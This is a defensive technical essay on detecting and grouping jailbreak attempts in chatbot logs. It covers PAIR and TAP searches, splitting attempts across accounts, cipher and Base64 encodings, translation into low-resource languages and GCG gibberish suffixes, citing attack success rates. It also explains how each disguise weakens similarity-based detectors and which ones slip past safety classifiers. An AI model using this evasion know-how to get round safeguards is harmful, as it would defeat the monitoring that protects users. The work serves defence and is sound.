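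This detection method transfers imperfectly to language models. An attack on an image classifier has to send similar queries, because each label reveals very little and the attacker must try many slightly different pictures to learn which changes help. An attacker model reads a written refusal and can change the setting from a ship to a monastery in its next attempt. PAIR's revisions may often be similar, but they don't have to be. Chen, Carlini and Wagner did consider attackers who disguise each query as ordinary traffic, and their detector withstood the disguises they tried. But those disguises were for pictures, and a language model can reword a prompt very easily.

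Honest users send similar queries too. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of stills from a security camera, which a similarity detector may report as an attack. On a chatbot, the same could happen to a programmer who pastes the same file 20 times with small changes, or a student who keeps rewording a question. Comparing only prompts that a classifier has already flagged would avoid most of these false alarms, although a security professional whose work keeps triggering the classifier would still look suspicious.

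The same paper describes an alternative that doesn't depend on similarity between queries. An image classifier is least certain about pictures close to the boundary between two labels, and attackers tend to send many of them, so the detector counts these queries in each account. A chatbot provider could also count the prompts that a safety classifier barely allows or barely blocks. That count would rise during a PAIR search even if the attacker model produced a new scenario every time.

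Brown and colleagues built what they describe as the first stateful defences for individual users of language models. Their simplest version runs a classifier on the user's most recent prompts together (fewer than 100). An attacker can defeat it by sending enough harmless prompts to push the harmful ones out of that set. The improved version scores every prompt for harmfulness as it arrives and keeps up to 30 of the highest-scoring ones from the user's whole history. A language model then uses these prompts together to classify the user as dangerous or not.

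The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen harmful case above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Attackers who split a dangerous task into innocent-looking questions are harder to detect than those who use jailbreaks. With Llama 3 70B as the reader, the AUC for detecting them rose from 0.71 for single prompts to 0.86 for users. With a much smaller model trained for the task, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. The trained model had already reached 0.89 on single PAIR-style jailbreaks. The 30-prompt record also improved detection of PAIR users, but false alarms still rose sharply when attackers mixed in many harmless prompts.

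The record also groups a user's most suspicious prompts whether or not they share any wording, so a reviewer can read 30 prompts from one person side by side and look for a common goal. It can't show whether two users are running the same attack.

### Several accounts, or another model

These per-user methods all assume that the provider knows which queries come from the same person. Chen, Carlini and Wagner allowed for attackers who open new accounts. They measured their detector's strength by how many accounts an attacker would lose before succeeding, which matters if each account requires something like a phone number or a valid credit card. But *Stateful Detection of Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022) points out that once an attacker changes accounts, the defender no longer knows that the old and new queries belong together.

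An attacker can also spread the attempts across accounts from the start. A detector that compares each query with its k nearest predecessors needs k earlier queries from the same account, so an attacker who sends fewer than k from each account will never trigger it. TAP's average of 16 prompts per request against GPT-4o could be split across four accounts with four prompts each. *Blacklight* (2020), a later defence for image classifiers, reports that the original detector clears its record after every detection and so catches only a small proportion of an attack's queries. This further helps a persistent attacker with several accounts.

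The provider could instead compare each flagged prompt with prompts from all users. Locality-sensitive hashing makes it practical to compare wording at that scale, and it would group the two versions of the ship's-baker story even if they came from different accounts. It would not connect them to the food-historian prompt. Comparing embeddings might, but it would also match prompts from the many people who ask about the same subjects and have nothing to do with the attack.

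When there are many attempts, their timing and volume provide further clues. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, 2026) recommends monitoring traffic in batches as well as checking each conversation, because an automated search against deployed classifiers drew so many flags.

Monitoring a commercial chatbot will not reveal attempts that the attacker made on another model. Someone can run PAIR or TAP against an open model on a private computer and send only the finished prompt to the chatbot. Chen, Carlini and Wagner acknowledged that their method cannot detect attacks prepared in this way.

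A prompt is less likely to work when moved to a different model. Of the 49 TAP prompts that jailbroke the open model Vicuna, 20 also worked on GPT-4o, 7 on GPT-4 and 4 on Claude 3 Opus. Chao and colleagues found that 27% of PAIR's successful prompts against Vicuna worked on GPT-4 and none worked on Claude 2. At these rates, most attackers would have to send several prepared prompts per request, which would leave a short series of prompts to group. An attacker who succeeds on the first try leaves only one prompt and its answer for the defender to group by.

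## Prompts written in cipher or code

An attacker can remove the wording that prompts share without a language model, by putting them into a cipher or a computer code. This changes every character of a request, and a capable chatbot can still read the result. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2023) tested this in *GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* with a method they called CipherChat. They encoded 199 unsafe requests from each of 11 subject areas, in English and Chinese. They sent each request to the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 after an introduction that explained the code and gave a few encoded examples.

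The English codes included Morse, ASCII (which gives every character a number) and the Caesar cipher (which moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet). On requests about crime, GPT-4's answers were unsafe 73% of the time in Caesar, 68% in ASCII and 55% in Morse, compared with 1% when the examples and requests were in plain English. GPT-3.5 was safer largely because it couldn't follow the codes. Human readers found none of its Caesar or Morse replies sensible, compared with 94% of GPT-4's Caesar replies and 86% of its Morse replies.

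Small models still have this accidental protection. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested four open models in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, and none could read Base64, a common text encoding. Larger models can read far more, and *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that cipher attacks still worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.5 through their ordinary interfaces. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (August 2026) described encrypted instructions that got past the safeguards of Grok and Gemini.

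Newer models resist some disguises better. In *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) turned 159 harmful requests into mathematics problems. The most effective version succeeded 32% of the time on GPT-5, up from 2.5% for the plain requests, and 60% of the time on the older GPT-4o-Mini, up from 12.6%. But Gemini 3 Flash was no more robust than its predecessor, and the attack succeeded on it 67% of the time.

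A developer who groups only the prompts that a safety classifier flags may miss many encoded attacks. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) encoded 100 harmful prompts in 19 ways and tested two open safety classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on them. Neither blocked more than two of the 100 prompts in any genuine cipher.

### What each code does to similarity

Codes differ greatly in how much of the similarity between prompts in a family they preserve. The table shows the five-gram similarity of pairs of harmless sentences before and after encoding.

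| Pair | Code | Plain similarity | Encoded similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "water the plants" / "water the whisky" | Letter substitution, same key | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| "water the plants" / "water the whisky" | Letter substitution, different keys | 0.33 | 0 |
| "water the plants" / "we water the plants" | Base64 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| "water the plants" / "I water the plants" | Base64 | 0.86 | 0 |
| "water the plants" / "give the shrubs a drink" | Morse | 0.03 | 0.27 |

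A substitution cipher with a fixed key replaces a given letter with the same substitute every time. Moving each letter one place along the alphabet turns "water the plants" into "xbufs uif qmbout" and "water the whisky" into "xbufs uif xijtlz". Enciphering maps each distinct five-gram to its own distinct five-gram, so the numbers of shared and distinct five-grams stay the same, and so does J. Copies of a script would still form one family if they all used the same key, but near-duplicate software wouldn't connect them to the plain-text version.

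The overlap disappears when each message uses a new key. Moving the letters of "water the whisky" two places instead of one gives "ycvgt vjg yjkuma", which has no five-grams in common with "xbufs uif qmbout". How much this splits a family depends on the number of keys. The Caesar cipher has only 25, so 500 copies of one script with random keys would form about 25 groups of 20, which a reviewer could still manage. A general substitution can rearrange the alphabet in 26! ways (about 4 × 10²⁶), so random keys would practically never repeat and each copy would form its own group.

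Base64, which programs use to send files as text, encodes each block of three characters as four. For example, "water the plants" becomes "d2F0ZXIgdGhlIHBsYW50cw==", where "d2F0" stands for "wat". Putting "we " in front adds exactly one block and leaves the rest unchanged, so the two encoded versions share 20 of 24 five-grams. Putting "I " in front adds only two characters, which shifts the boundaries of every later block, and the result, "SSB3YXRlciB0aGUgcGxhbnRz", shares no five-grams with the original. A passage keeps its encoded form only if the number of characters before it leaves the same remainder when divided by three. An exploit that always comes first is unaffected, but prompts that place the same exploit after openings of random length would split into three groups.

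Base64 also makes small edits reduce similarity much more. In the earlier example of a 2,000-character prompt with 33 replaced words, the plain versions had a similarity of 0.74. If the replacements change the remainder at random, only about a third of the unedited stretches would still line up after encoding, and the similarity would fall to about 0.16. With the same 20 bands of 5, the encoded versions would match about 0.2% of the time, compared with 99% for the plain versions.

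Morse causes the opposite problem. With a space between letters and a slash between words, "water the plants" has 41 distinct five-grams and "give the shrubs a drink" has 54. Of the 75 different five-grams in total, 20 appear in both sentences, although the sentences have almost no wording in common. Fewer than 200 five-grams are possible in Morse if the message contains only letters, compared with the textbook's 3.2 million for English. A prompt of several paragraphs would use most of them, so two unrelated prompts could easily pass a threshold of 0.6 and end up in one family. ASCII numbers have a milder form of this problem, because five characters cover barely more than one letter. Longer runs help, and with three symbols, a run must be 14 characters long to allow more than 3.2 million possibilities.

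Some attackers swap letters for look-alikes from another alphabet, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin one, which leaves the text readable to a person. If every copy of a script has one letter in ten swapped at random, a given letter is the same in two copies with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82, and a run of five letters matches with probability 0.82⁵, or 0.37. The two copies then have a similarity of 0.37/(2 − 0.37), or 0.23. Software can undo the swaps completely by changing every look-alike back to the standard letter before it cuts the text into five-grams.

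### What embeddings make of encoded text

An embedding model learns mostly from ordinary language, so it has little basis for representing the meaning of a prompt written in Base64 or an unfamiliar cipher. It may place such prompts close together only because they all look like random characters. At best, this would group them by technique rather than by the attacker's goal.

Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026) report in *Reflex-Guard* that their small embedding model barely distinguishes encoded prompts from harmless ones, and that a classifier can't detect them well unless the software decodes them first. With a decoding step, their system caught every Base64 prompt in the test. A larger embedding model might capture the meaning of some Base64 text without decoding, but no published test seems to show whether embeddings group encoded jailbreaks by code, by goal or by something else.

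Text encrypted with a fixed key can retain some information about its subject. *Selective Token-Level Cryptographic Redaction for Privacy-Preserving Clinical Deployment of Large Language Models* (2026) describes retraining a language model to sort medical abstracts into five categories when every word was encrypted. With one encryption method, its accuracy was 49%, compared with 63% on plain text. Because a given word always had the same encrypted form, the model could learn which forms went with which diseases, though some of the 49% probably came from guessing common categories. This approach needs plenty of labelled text encrypted with the same key, which a defender won't have if the attacker keeps changing the key.

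Differences in prompt length can also produce groups that seem meaningful. In their study of the two safety classifiers, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the classifiers' internal activations separated harmful from harmless encoded prompts. Using an ordinary significance test, they found signs of separation for 17 of the 19 encodings in Llama Guard 3. Only six remained after they controlled for length differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, and further checks reduced this to three. Longer messages usually stay longer when encoded, so a developer who finds a cluster of encoded prompts should check whether length explains it.

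### Decoding before grouping

If the software can decode a prompt, it can compare the result with the rest of the log in the usual ways, but it first has to find the prompts worth decoding. *Broken-Token* (2025) describes a test that measures the average number of characters per token. Common English words are often single tokens, while unfamiliar strings break into many short ones, so encoded text has a lower average. This measure separated encoded from ordinary text with over 99% accuracy, and it takes almost no extra computation because the model has to divide the text into tokens anyway. Many of the prompts it finds will be harmless, since programmers often paste Base64 into chatbots.

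The next step is to try decoding the prompt with the likely codes. *DecipherGuard* (2025) describes a decoder that does this before the prompt reaches a safety classifier. It uses standard software for Base64. For the Caesar cipher, it tries all 25 shifts and uses a language detector to pick the version that looks most like English. Decoding the 500 randomly shifted copies this way would merge the 25 groups back into one.

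Base64 decoders also need to check that their output is real language. The rule that Ahmed and colleagues print for recognising Base64 accepts any four consecutive characters from its alphabet, which includes all the ordinary letters, so it would accept "Water". A decoder that relied only on this rule would turn plain English into nonsense. It should therefore keep a decoded version only if that version reads better than the original. The decoder also needs the original capitals, because Base64 treats "d" and "D" as different symbols. Near-duplicate software often ignores capitals, and Base64 prompts cannot be decoded reliably from a log that stores only lower-case text.

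Attackers can put one code inside another. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026), a study of attacks on AI payment agents, recommends decoding repeatedly until the text stops changing and scanning the result after each pass. The study's scanner detected look-alike letters and invisible characters directly but needed a separate decoding step to detect Base64.

A general substitution cipher can be solved using the statistics of English, without trying all 4 × 10²⁶ keys, which would be infeasible. Specifying the key takes log₂(26!) bits, or about 88. English is so predictable that each letter of a message rules out roughly 3.2 bits' worth of keys. After 88/3.2, or about 28 letters, usually only one key gives a sensible text. An 80-character payload has more than twice that many letters. Solving programs adjust a trial key until the output resembles English, and researchers have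 also trained neural networks to solve these ciphers, such as *ALICE* (2025).

A language model can serve as a more general decoder, but its output may be made up. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) describes small models that stated they had decoded a Base64 request and then responded to something else entirely. Mistral 7B answered a hacking request with a recipe for tomato sauce and a request about ransomware with the opening of Hamlet. A developer who grouped prompts by decodings like these would put the hacking request with prompts about cooking. For any code with a definite rule, software can easily check a decoding by encoding the proposed text again and comparing the result with the original prompt.

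Grouping has an advantage over filtering here because it can be done after the chatbot has answered. Zhang, Feng and colleagues cite a proof by other researchers that no filter much faster than the model it protects can catch every disguised prompt. The proof applies to filters that must decide before the chatbot answers. A developer who reviews a log the next day can use at least as much computing power on one suspicious prompt as the chatbot did.

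### Patterns that survive a change of key

Software can sometimes group prompts written in substitution ciphers without solving the ciphers. If the attacker keeps the spaces, changing the key doesn't change the word lengths, so "water the plants" always becomes words of five, three and six letters. Many other phrases have those three lengths, but two different 50-word passages are unlikely to have the same sequence of lengths by chance.

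The pattern of repeated letters is more informative. It can be recorded by numbering letters in order of first appearance and giving a repeated letter the same number each time. "Water the plants" becomes 1 2 3 4 5, 3 6 4, 7 8 2 9 3 10, and "Water the whisky" becomes 1 2 3 4 5, 3 6 4, 1 6 7 8 9 10. These numbers are the same under every substitution key. If each number or space counts as one character, the two sentences share six of eighteen five-grams, so their similarity returns to 0.33 even if their ciphertexts have nothing in common.

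This works because the sentences begin alike. If a shared passage follows different openings, its letters will have different numbers. The software can avoid this by numbering every short run of text from 1, but the runs must be longer because five letters can form only 52 patterns of repetition, while 12 can form about 4.2 million. Some of those patterns are far more common than others in English, so a run of 20 or more letters would probably be safer.

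Simple substitution also preserves the letter frequencies, sorted from highest to lowest. "Water the plants" has one letter that occurs three times, two that occur twice and seven that occur once, and its ciphertext has the same counts under any key. Long English texts all have similar sorted frequencies, so this feature can help show that a prompt is a simple substitution of English, but it won't do much to separate one message from another.

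An attacker can remove these patterns by deleting spaces or by using a cipher that replaces the same letter differently each time. Good modern encryption with a new key reveals little more than the message's approximate length. The chatbot then needs the key, and usually a program, to decrypt the text, and a developer can look for these in the rest of the conversation.

### Private rules

A code that the attacker has just made up won't be on any decoder's list, but the model still has to learn its rule. In earlier cipher attacks, the model could learn the rule through fine-tuning, in which a customer trains a copy of the model on extra examples, and later prompts did not have to mention it. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks* shows that attackers no longer need fine-tuning, but without it they generally have to explain the code within the conversation. A developer who saves only the flagged message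 may lose an explanation that came several turns earlier.

The explanation of the code can show that prompts belong to the same family. CipherChat used the same introduction for every request in a given code and the same examples for every request in one subject area. If an introduction and its examples run to 1,000 characters and each encoded request to 100, the length formula gives a similarity of 1,000/1,200, or 0.83. Ordinary near-duplicate software would group these prompts without decoding them, unless an attacker model reworded the introduction each time.

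Some disguises follow no fixed rule that a defender could reverse. A helper model produced the mathematics problems that worked on GPT-5 by restating each request. When a program only added mathematical notation to the readable text, the attacks succeeded 11% of the time on average, close to the rate for unencoded requests. A defender can strip out added notation mechanically, but recovering a restated request requires a model that can interpret the problem.

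When a chatbot gives a real answer to a coded prompt, it must have worked out the meaning, and its own text may contain the decoded request. *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Model* (2025) found that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, often decoded the request correctly and recognised that it might be harmful. Those steps would give the developer readable text to group. Without them, the reply usually still shows the subject, unless it is also in cipher.

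Refusals are much less informative. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 99% of harmful requests written in look-alike letters, but also refused 99% of harmless ones on the same themes, compared with only 10% of the harmless requests in plain text. When the researchers kept the message announcing an encoding but left the harmless request in ordinary letters, the model still refused 83% of the time. It was reacting mostly to the announcement, so grouping prompts by refusal would put harmless and harmful ones together.

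## Prompts translated into low-resource languages

Translation also changes nearly every character of a prompt, but the result is ordinary text like that written by millions of people. Attackers have had most success with low-resource languages, which have little written text for a model to learn from. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) classifies languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. Languages above 1% are high-resource, those between 0.1% and 1% are medium-resource, and those below 0.1% are low-resource. This measure ignores the number of speakers, so Bengali counts as low-resource despite having about 285 million native speakers. Other researchers use different boundaries, and *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) puts Bengali in the middle group.

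Yong and colleagues translated 520 harmful requests into 12 languages with Google Translate, sent them to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and translated the replies back into English. Fewer than 1% of the requests worked in English, compared with 53% in Zulu, 43% in Scots Gaelic, 29% in Hmong and 16% in Guarani. An attacker who tried all four of these low-resource languages would have succeeded with 79% of the requests, compared with 22% for the four mid-resource languages and 11% for the four high-resource ones.

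The lower success rates in Hmong and Guarani were due more to GPT-4 misunderstanding the prompts than to it refusing them. About two thirds of its replies in those languages were unclear, and often it just identified the language or translated the request. The attack therefore works best in a language that safety training mostly did not cover but that the model still understands.

Deng and colleagues had native speakers translate 315 harmful prompts into nine languages, three from each group. The table shows how often the June 2023 versions of ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave unsafe answers.

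| Language group | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| High-resource | 4.3% | 3.6% |
| Medium-resource | 11.3% | 4.1% |
| Low-resource | 14.9% | 10.2% |

GPT-4 gave unsafe answers 41% of the time on average when a popular English jailbreak script preceded each translated request, compared with 28% when the same script preceded requests in English.

### How far the gap has closed

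The safety gap between English and other languages has narrowed in the major developers' models, and reversed in some. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) reran Deng's 315 prompts in all ten languages on 16 newer models, mostly faster, cheaper ones from five developers. They varied the randomness settings to make 61 configurations and ran every prompt ten times. Depending on the configuration, 2.3% to 28.1% of the answers were unsafe.

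English was the least safe language in 22 of the 61 configurations, including every Grok and DeepSeek configuration. The Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22% of the English prompts and 12% of the Bengali ones. Only about 2% of their replies in low-resource languages showed signs of misunderstanding, so misunderstanding alone does not explain the difference. GPT models, however, were often still least safe in Swahili or Javanese. Their overall unsafe rates of 4.2% to 6.6% are close to the 5.5% that Deng's figures imply for GPT-4 in 2023, although the newer GPT models were small and a different judge scored the answers.

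In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), government institutes from several countries tested two open models in ten languages. Human reviewers found that the share of acceptable answers stayed within about 10% to 15% of the English figure. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest area. In Japanese, Korean and Swahili, at least one of the models responded acceptably to only about half of the jailbreak prompts.

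Anthropic tested its Claude Mythos Preview model in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian and found minimal differences between them, according to *Section 8*, a summary of the model's 2026 safety report. All seven languages are more common online than Zulu or Guarani. Most safety benchmarks cover only 10 to 20 of the world's 7,000 or more languages, according to *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a paper from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

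Small open models still have a large safety gap between high-resource and low-resource languages. In *Minionese*, Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) translated 385 harmful prompts into 17 languages and tested three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B went along with about 8% of the prompts in high-resource languages but 97% in Zulu and 100% in Yoruba. These figures probably overstate the danger, because the researchers counted every coherent reply that was not a refusal as a success, even if the model had misunderstood the request.

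Persistent attackers can still get past commercial models. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) held multi-turn conversations in Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu. Automated attacks succeeded 59.8% of the time on average, and human testers raised that to 75.8%.

### One family becomes many

A prompt and its translation have almost no five-grams in common. In Swahili, "water the plants" is "mwagilia mimea maji", and the Jaccard similarity of the two is 0. Names, numbers, web addresses and code often stay the same in translation, and related languages share some word stems, but this overlap is rarely enough to reach a similarity threshold of 0.6.

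Prompts that are similar in one language stay fairly similar when they are all translated into the same second language. "Water the plants" and "water the flowers" have a similarity of 0.32 in English. Their Swahili versions, "mwagilia mimea maji" and "mwagilia maua maji", share 8 of 21 five-grams, a similarity of 0.38. If an attacker runs one long role-play script through the same translation system with different requests at the end, the script should come out nearly the same each time. The length formula then applies as it does in English, and the Swahili copies form one family and the Zulu copies another.

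Yong and colleagues translated each request without adding any jailbreak text, so two different requests in Zulu had no exploit text in common. Translating one request into four languages gives four one-off prompts. Their full low-resource experiment would have added 2,080 prompts to a log, with little text for near-duplicate software to match.

Splitting a family matters most when a developer ignores small groups to save time. Suppose an attacker has 60 versions of one script, and the developer reviews only groups of at least ten. In English, the 60 prompts form a single group that a reviewer will see. If the attacker translates five prompts into each of 12 languages, they form 12 groups of five, and the reviewer sees none of them. The attacker would need at least seven languages to keep every group below ten.

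Lowering the minimum to five would recover the 12 groups, along with many unrelated small ones. The reviewer would also have to realise that the 12 groups belong together, which requires reading 12 languages or having some way to compare them.

### Translating the log first

One remedy is to translate every prompt into English before grouping. The existing software then works on the whole log, and a reviewer can read the results. The attacker may well have used a public translation service, and the developer can use the same one to translate the prompts back.

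However, the English versions will not be identical. One prompt may come back as "water the plants" and another as "irrigate the plants", which have a similarity of only 0.35. Suppose two translations of a 2,000-character script are translated back into English, each with one word in ten changed, in different places. Each keeps about 85% of the original five-grams, so they share about 0.85², or 72%. Their similarity is then 0.72/(2 − 0.72), or 0.57, just below the 0.6 threshold. A developer who translates first should therefore lower the threshold or compare the translations with embeddings.

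Translation can also introduce errors that change a prompt's subject. Deng and colleagues used human translators and checked their work, but native speakers who later rated 945 of the translated prompts for Zhang, Patel and colleagues found noticeable problems in 11%. A request about stealing a car had become a question about warming one up. If the developer's software made the same mistake, it would group that request with ordinary questions about starting a car in winter.

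Machine translation needs far more correction in some languages than in others. Canadian testers in the government exercise had to heavily edit translations into Cantonese because the software kept confusing it with Mandarin.

Cost is a smaller obstacle. Yong and colleagues gave Google's price for translation as $0.02 per 1,000 characters. At that price, translating a million prompts of 2,000 characters each would cost $40,000, and translating only the flagged ones would cost much less. An attacker would pay about ten cents to translate 60 requests of 80 characters each.

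As with ciphers, a target model that gives useful help must have understood the prompt, so it can usually translate the prompt or describe it in English, as in Anthropic's Clio system. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page lists scores for Claude models by language. The lowest available scores are for Yoruba, from 87.0% to 98.5%, while German scores range from 97.4% to 99.5%.

### Comparing meaning across languages

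The other remedy is a multilingual embedding model, which places sentences with the same meaning close together whatever their language. This avoids the translation step, and k-means can then group the whole log at once. In the best case, the 12 groups of five would become one group of 60.

A sentence-retrieval test measures this directly. The tester gives the model a Swahili sentence and checks whether the closest of many English sentences is its translation. An average over 100 languages can hide failures in the rarest ones, so a developer should check the result for each language.

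Zhang, Patel and colleagues provide less direct evidence. They used LaBSE, a multilingual embedding model, to score how close each translated prompt was to its English original, and compared the scores with native speakers' ratings. The rank correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none, was 0.18 in Bengali, 0.15 in Thai and −0.02 in Chinese. Most translations were good, which makes it hard for any score to separate them, so LaBSE might still do well at retrieval. But a small difference in its scores isn't reliable evidence of a difference in meaning.

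Zhang, Patel and colleagues cite earlier work that found physical concepts align less well across languages than abstract ones. Requests about weapons or theft might therefore be harder to match across languages than requests about discrimination.

Researchers have also tried to train safety models that work across languages. *CREST* (2025) describes a classifier for 100 languages, trained on only 13 high-resource ones chosen to represent groups of similar languages. *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (2026) proposes learning representations of a prompt's intention that do not depend on its language. Such representations would suit grouping prompts by goal, which a classifier that only labels them safe or unsafe cannot do.

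### Why both remedies weaken in rare languages

Translation systems and embedding models learn from text, often from sentences paired with their translations, and low-resource languages have little of either. This shortage leaves gaps both in a chatbot's safety training and in the translation and embedding tools a defender would use to group the prompts.

The accuracy of moderation tools can vary widely between test sets and languages. In *SingGuard* (2026), one version of the safety classifier Qwen3Guard had an F1 score of 0.84 on one multilingual set and 0.52 on a harder one called RTP-LX, while WildGuard fell from 0.77 to 0.55. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of harmful prompts caught, and a perfect score is 1. Language is only part of the reason for these drops, because RTP-LX includes subtle harms such as microaggressions, which language models judge poorly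 across its 28 languages, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). Local tuning doesn't always solve the problem. *LionGuard 2* (2025), a moderation system that covers Singapore's languages, beat five other safety models in Chinese and Malay but was only moderately accurate in Tamil.

Whether a language is low-resource is a poor predictor of whether the tools will fail in it, so a developer needs to measure their performance in each language separately. In the government exercise, an AI judge disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of Japanese answers, 15.0% of Telugu answers and 8.3% of French answers, but on no more than 5% of Swahili answers.

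Marx and Dunaiski concluded that poor translation limited their automated attacks. Zhang, Patel and colleagues found that translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder a prompt was to handle safely in another language, but they used single-turn prompts, most of them well translated. If good translation matters in longer conversations, attackers who speak the language are more dangerous than those who rely on machine translation. Their prompts also won't have a translation system's repeated phrasing, so they will be harder to group by wording.

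### Mixed languages and changed scripts

Some attackers translate only part of a prompt. Ifebi and colleagues left the sentence in English and translated just the words that made it harmful. With Zulu words, this worked on 85% of prompts against Llama and 62% against Aya, another small open model. Partly translated prompts are also easier to group than fully translated ones. When a long English script comes before a short translated request, copies of the script remain near-duplicates, even if one request is in Zulu and the other in Guarani. The same applies to Deng's combination of an English script with translated requests.

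Switching languages throughout the script would lower the similarity more. Suppose each copy has one word in five, chosen at random, translated into one of many languages. A given word is in English in both copies with probability 0.8², or 0.64. In text made of five-letter words, half of the five-grams touch one word and half touch two, so about (0.64 + 0.64²)/2, or 52%, will match. The similarity is then 0.52/(2 − 0.52), or about 0.35. Translating the prompts back into English would help, but the software would have to identify the language of each word.

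Transliteration means writing the sounds of a language in another script, such as Korean in Latin letters. Ifebi and colleagues found success rates of 98% to 99% with transliterated Korean on two models, but 0% with French written in a mixture of Latin and Cyrillic letters. They also found that transliteration weakened the models' internal signs of harmful content, so some of the "successes" may be cases in which the model didn't understand the request.

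If every copy uses the same transliteration rules, prompts within a language stay similar, much as they do under a fixed letter substitution. Different rules can remove that similarity. The Russian for "water the flowers" becomes "poley tsvety" in one common system and "polej cvety" in another, and these share no five-grams. Converting both back to Cyrillic would make them identical again. Informal spelling is harder to reverse because people don't follow a single system.

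### The cost to ordinary speakers

Treating rare languages as suspicious would group people by the language they speak. Yong and colleagues put the number of people who speak low-resource languages at about 1.2 billion. If a log has 1,000 prompts from ordinary Swahili speakers and five from the attacker in the earlier example, a rule that flags Swahili would be wrong about 99.5% of the prompts it flags. A rule against Hindi or Arabic in Latin letters would also flag people who type that way every day.

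Existing safety models are less accurate in some languages than in others. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) tested models that screen the activity of AI agents. Seven had a significantly higher false positive rate in Turkish, five in German and none in French. Across five small general-purpose models, the false positive rate was 0.9 percentage points higher in Swahili and Amharic (interval 0.3 to 1.4). The same increase in a chatbot would add 9,000 wrong flags per million harmless prompts. These five models also caught slightly fewer attacks in those two languages.

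The mix of languages an account uses is better evidence of an attack than any one language. An attacker who follows Yong's method may send the same request in Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani, a combination that very few people speak. Translators and language teachers might do this too, so the developer should check whether the repeated request is harmful before treating the account as an attacker's. An attacker could hide the mix by using a separate account for each language.

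## Optimised suffixes that read as gibberish

An optimised suffix is a string of word fragments and punctuation that software adds to the end of a forbidden request, chosen only for its effect on the model. Unlike an enciphered or translated prompt, the suffix has no meaning for a reader to recover. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known way of finding one, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). The search replaces one token at a time and keeps the replacement that makes the model most likely to begin its answer by agreeing to help, since a model that begins that way tends to continue. It needs the model's weights (the numbers set in training), so an outsider can run it only on a downloadable model.

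Fitting a separate suffix to each request worked for 99 of 100 requests to the open model Vicuna 7B. A single suffix optimised jointly on 25 requests worked on 98 of 100 new ones. On Llama 2, the shared suffix had a success rate of 84%, compared with 56% for individually fitted ones. Suffixes optimised on open models also worked on some commercial chatbots. When the researchers tried several suffixes on each of 388 requests, GPT-3.5 answered 86.6%, GPT-4 46.9% and Claude 2 only 2.1%.

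GCG does much worse on newer and larger models. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran it directly on three open models. It succeeded on 62.6% of harmful requests to the smallest, with half a billion parameters, but only 4.0% of those to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, with 20 billion. On coding requests, it succeeded against GPT-OSS-20B 12.3% of the time. The researchers kept their searches short to save computing power, so a patient attacker might do better. However, some older results are probably too high. When Tan and colleagues counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, the smallest model's rate rose from 62.6% to 93.3%.

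Suffixes optimised on open models now seem to fail most of the time against leading commercial ones. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) hid instructions in the emails and files that AI agents read. GCG succeeded 24.1% of the time on a small open model, but strings optimised on such models did not transfer to GPT-5. Attacks with full access to a model's weights are still improving. *Claudini* (2026) reports that search methods written by AI agents got up to 80% of test requests past an open safety classifier, compared with less than 50% for earlier methods. Optimised suffixes are a greater danger to developers who publish their models or rely on open classifiers, though a commercial developer's log may still contain many failed attempts.

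### One suffix used many times

Attackers can reuse a universal suffix word for word, but the suffix is too short to make grouping easy. As with the one-line exploit described earlier, most of the text still differs. Two prompts with the same 100-character suffix and different 80-character requests have a Jaccard similarity of only 0.38. With 20 bands of 5, the software would compare only about 15% of such pairs, and a threshold of 0.6 would then reject all of those.

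Jaccard similarity is low here because it counts everything the two prompts don't share. Containment avoids this problem by measuring how much of one text appears in another. For two sets of five-grams A and B, the containment of A in B is the number of items they share divided by the number in A. The text "water the plants" has 12 five-grams, all of which appear among the 32 in "please water the plants before lunch". The Jaccard similarity is 12/32, or 0.38, but the containment of the shorter text in the longer one is 1. A known suffix scores 1 in every prompt that includes it, however long the request. Software should check the whole prompt, because *Beyond Suffixes* (2026) describes optimised strings that go in front of the request.

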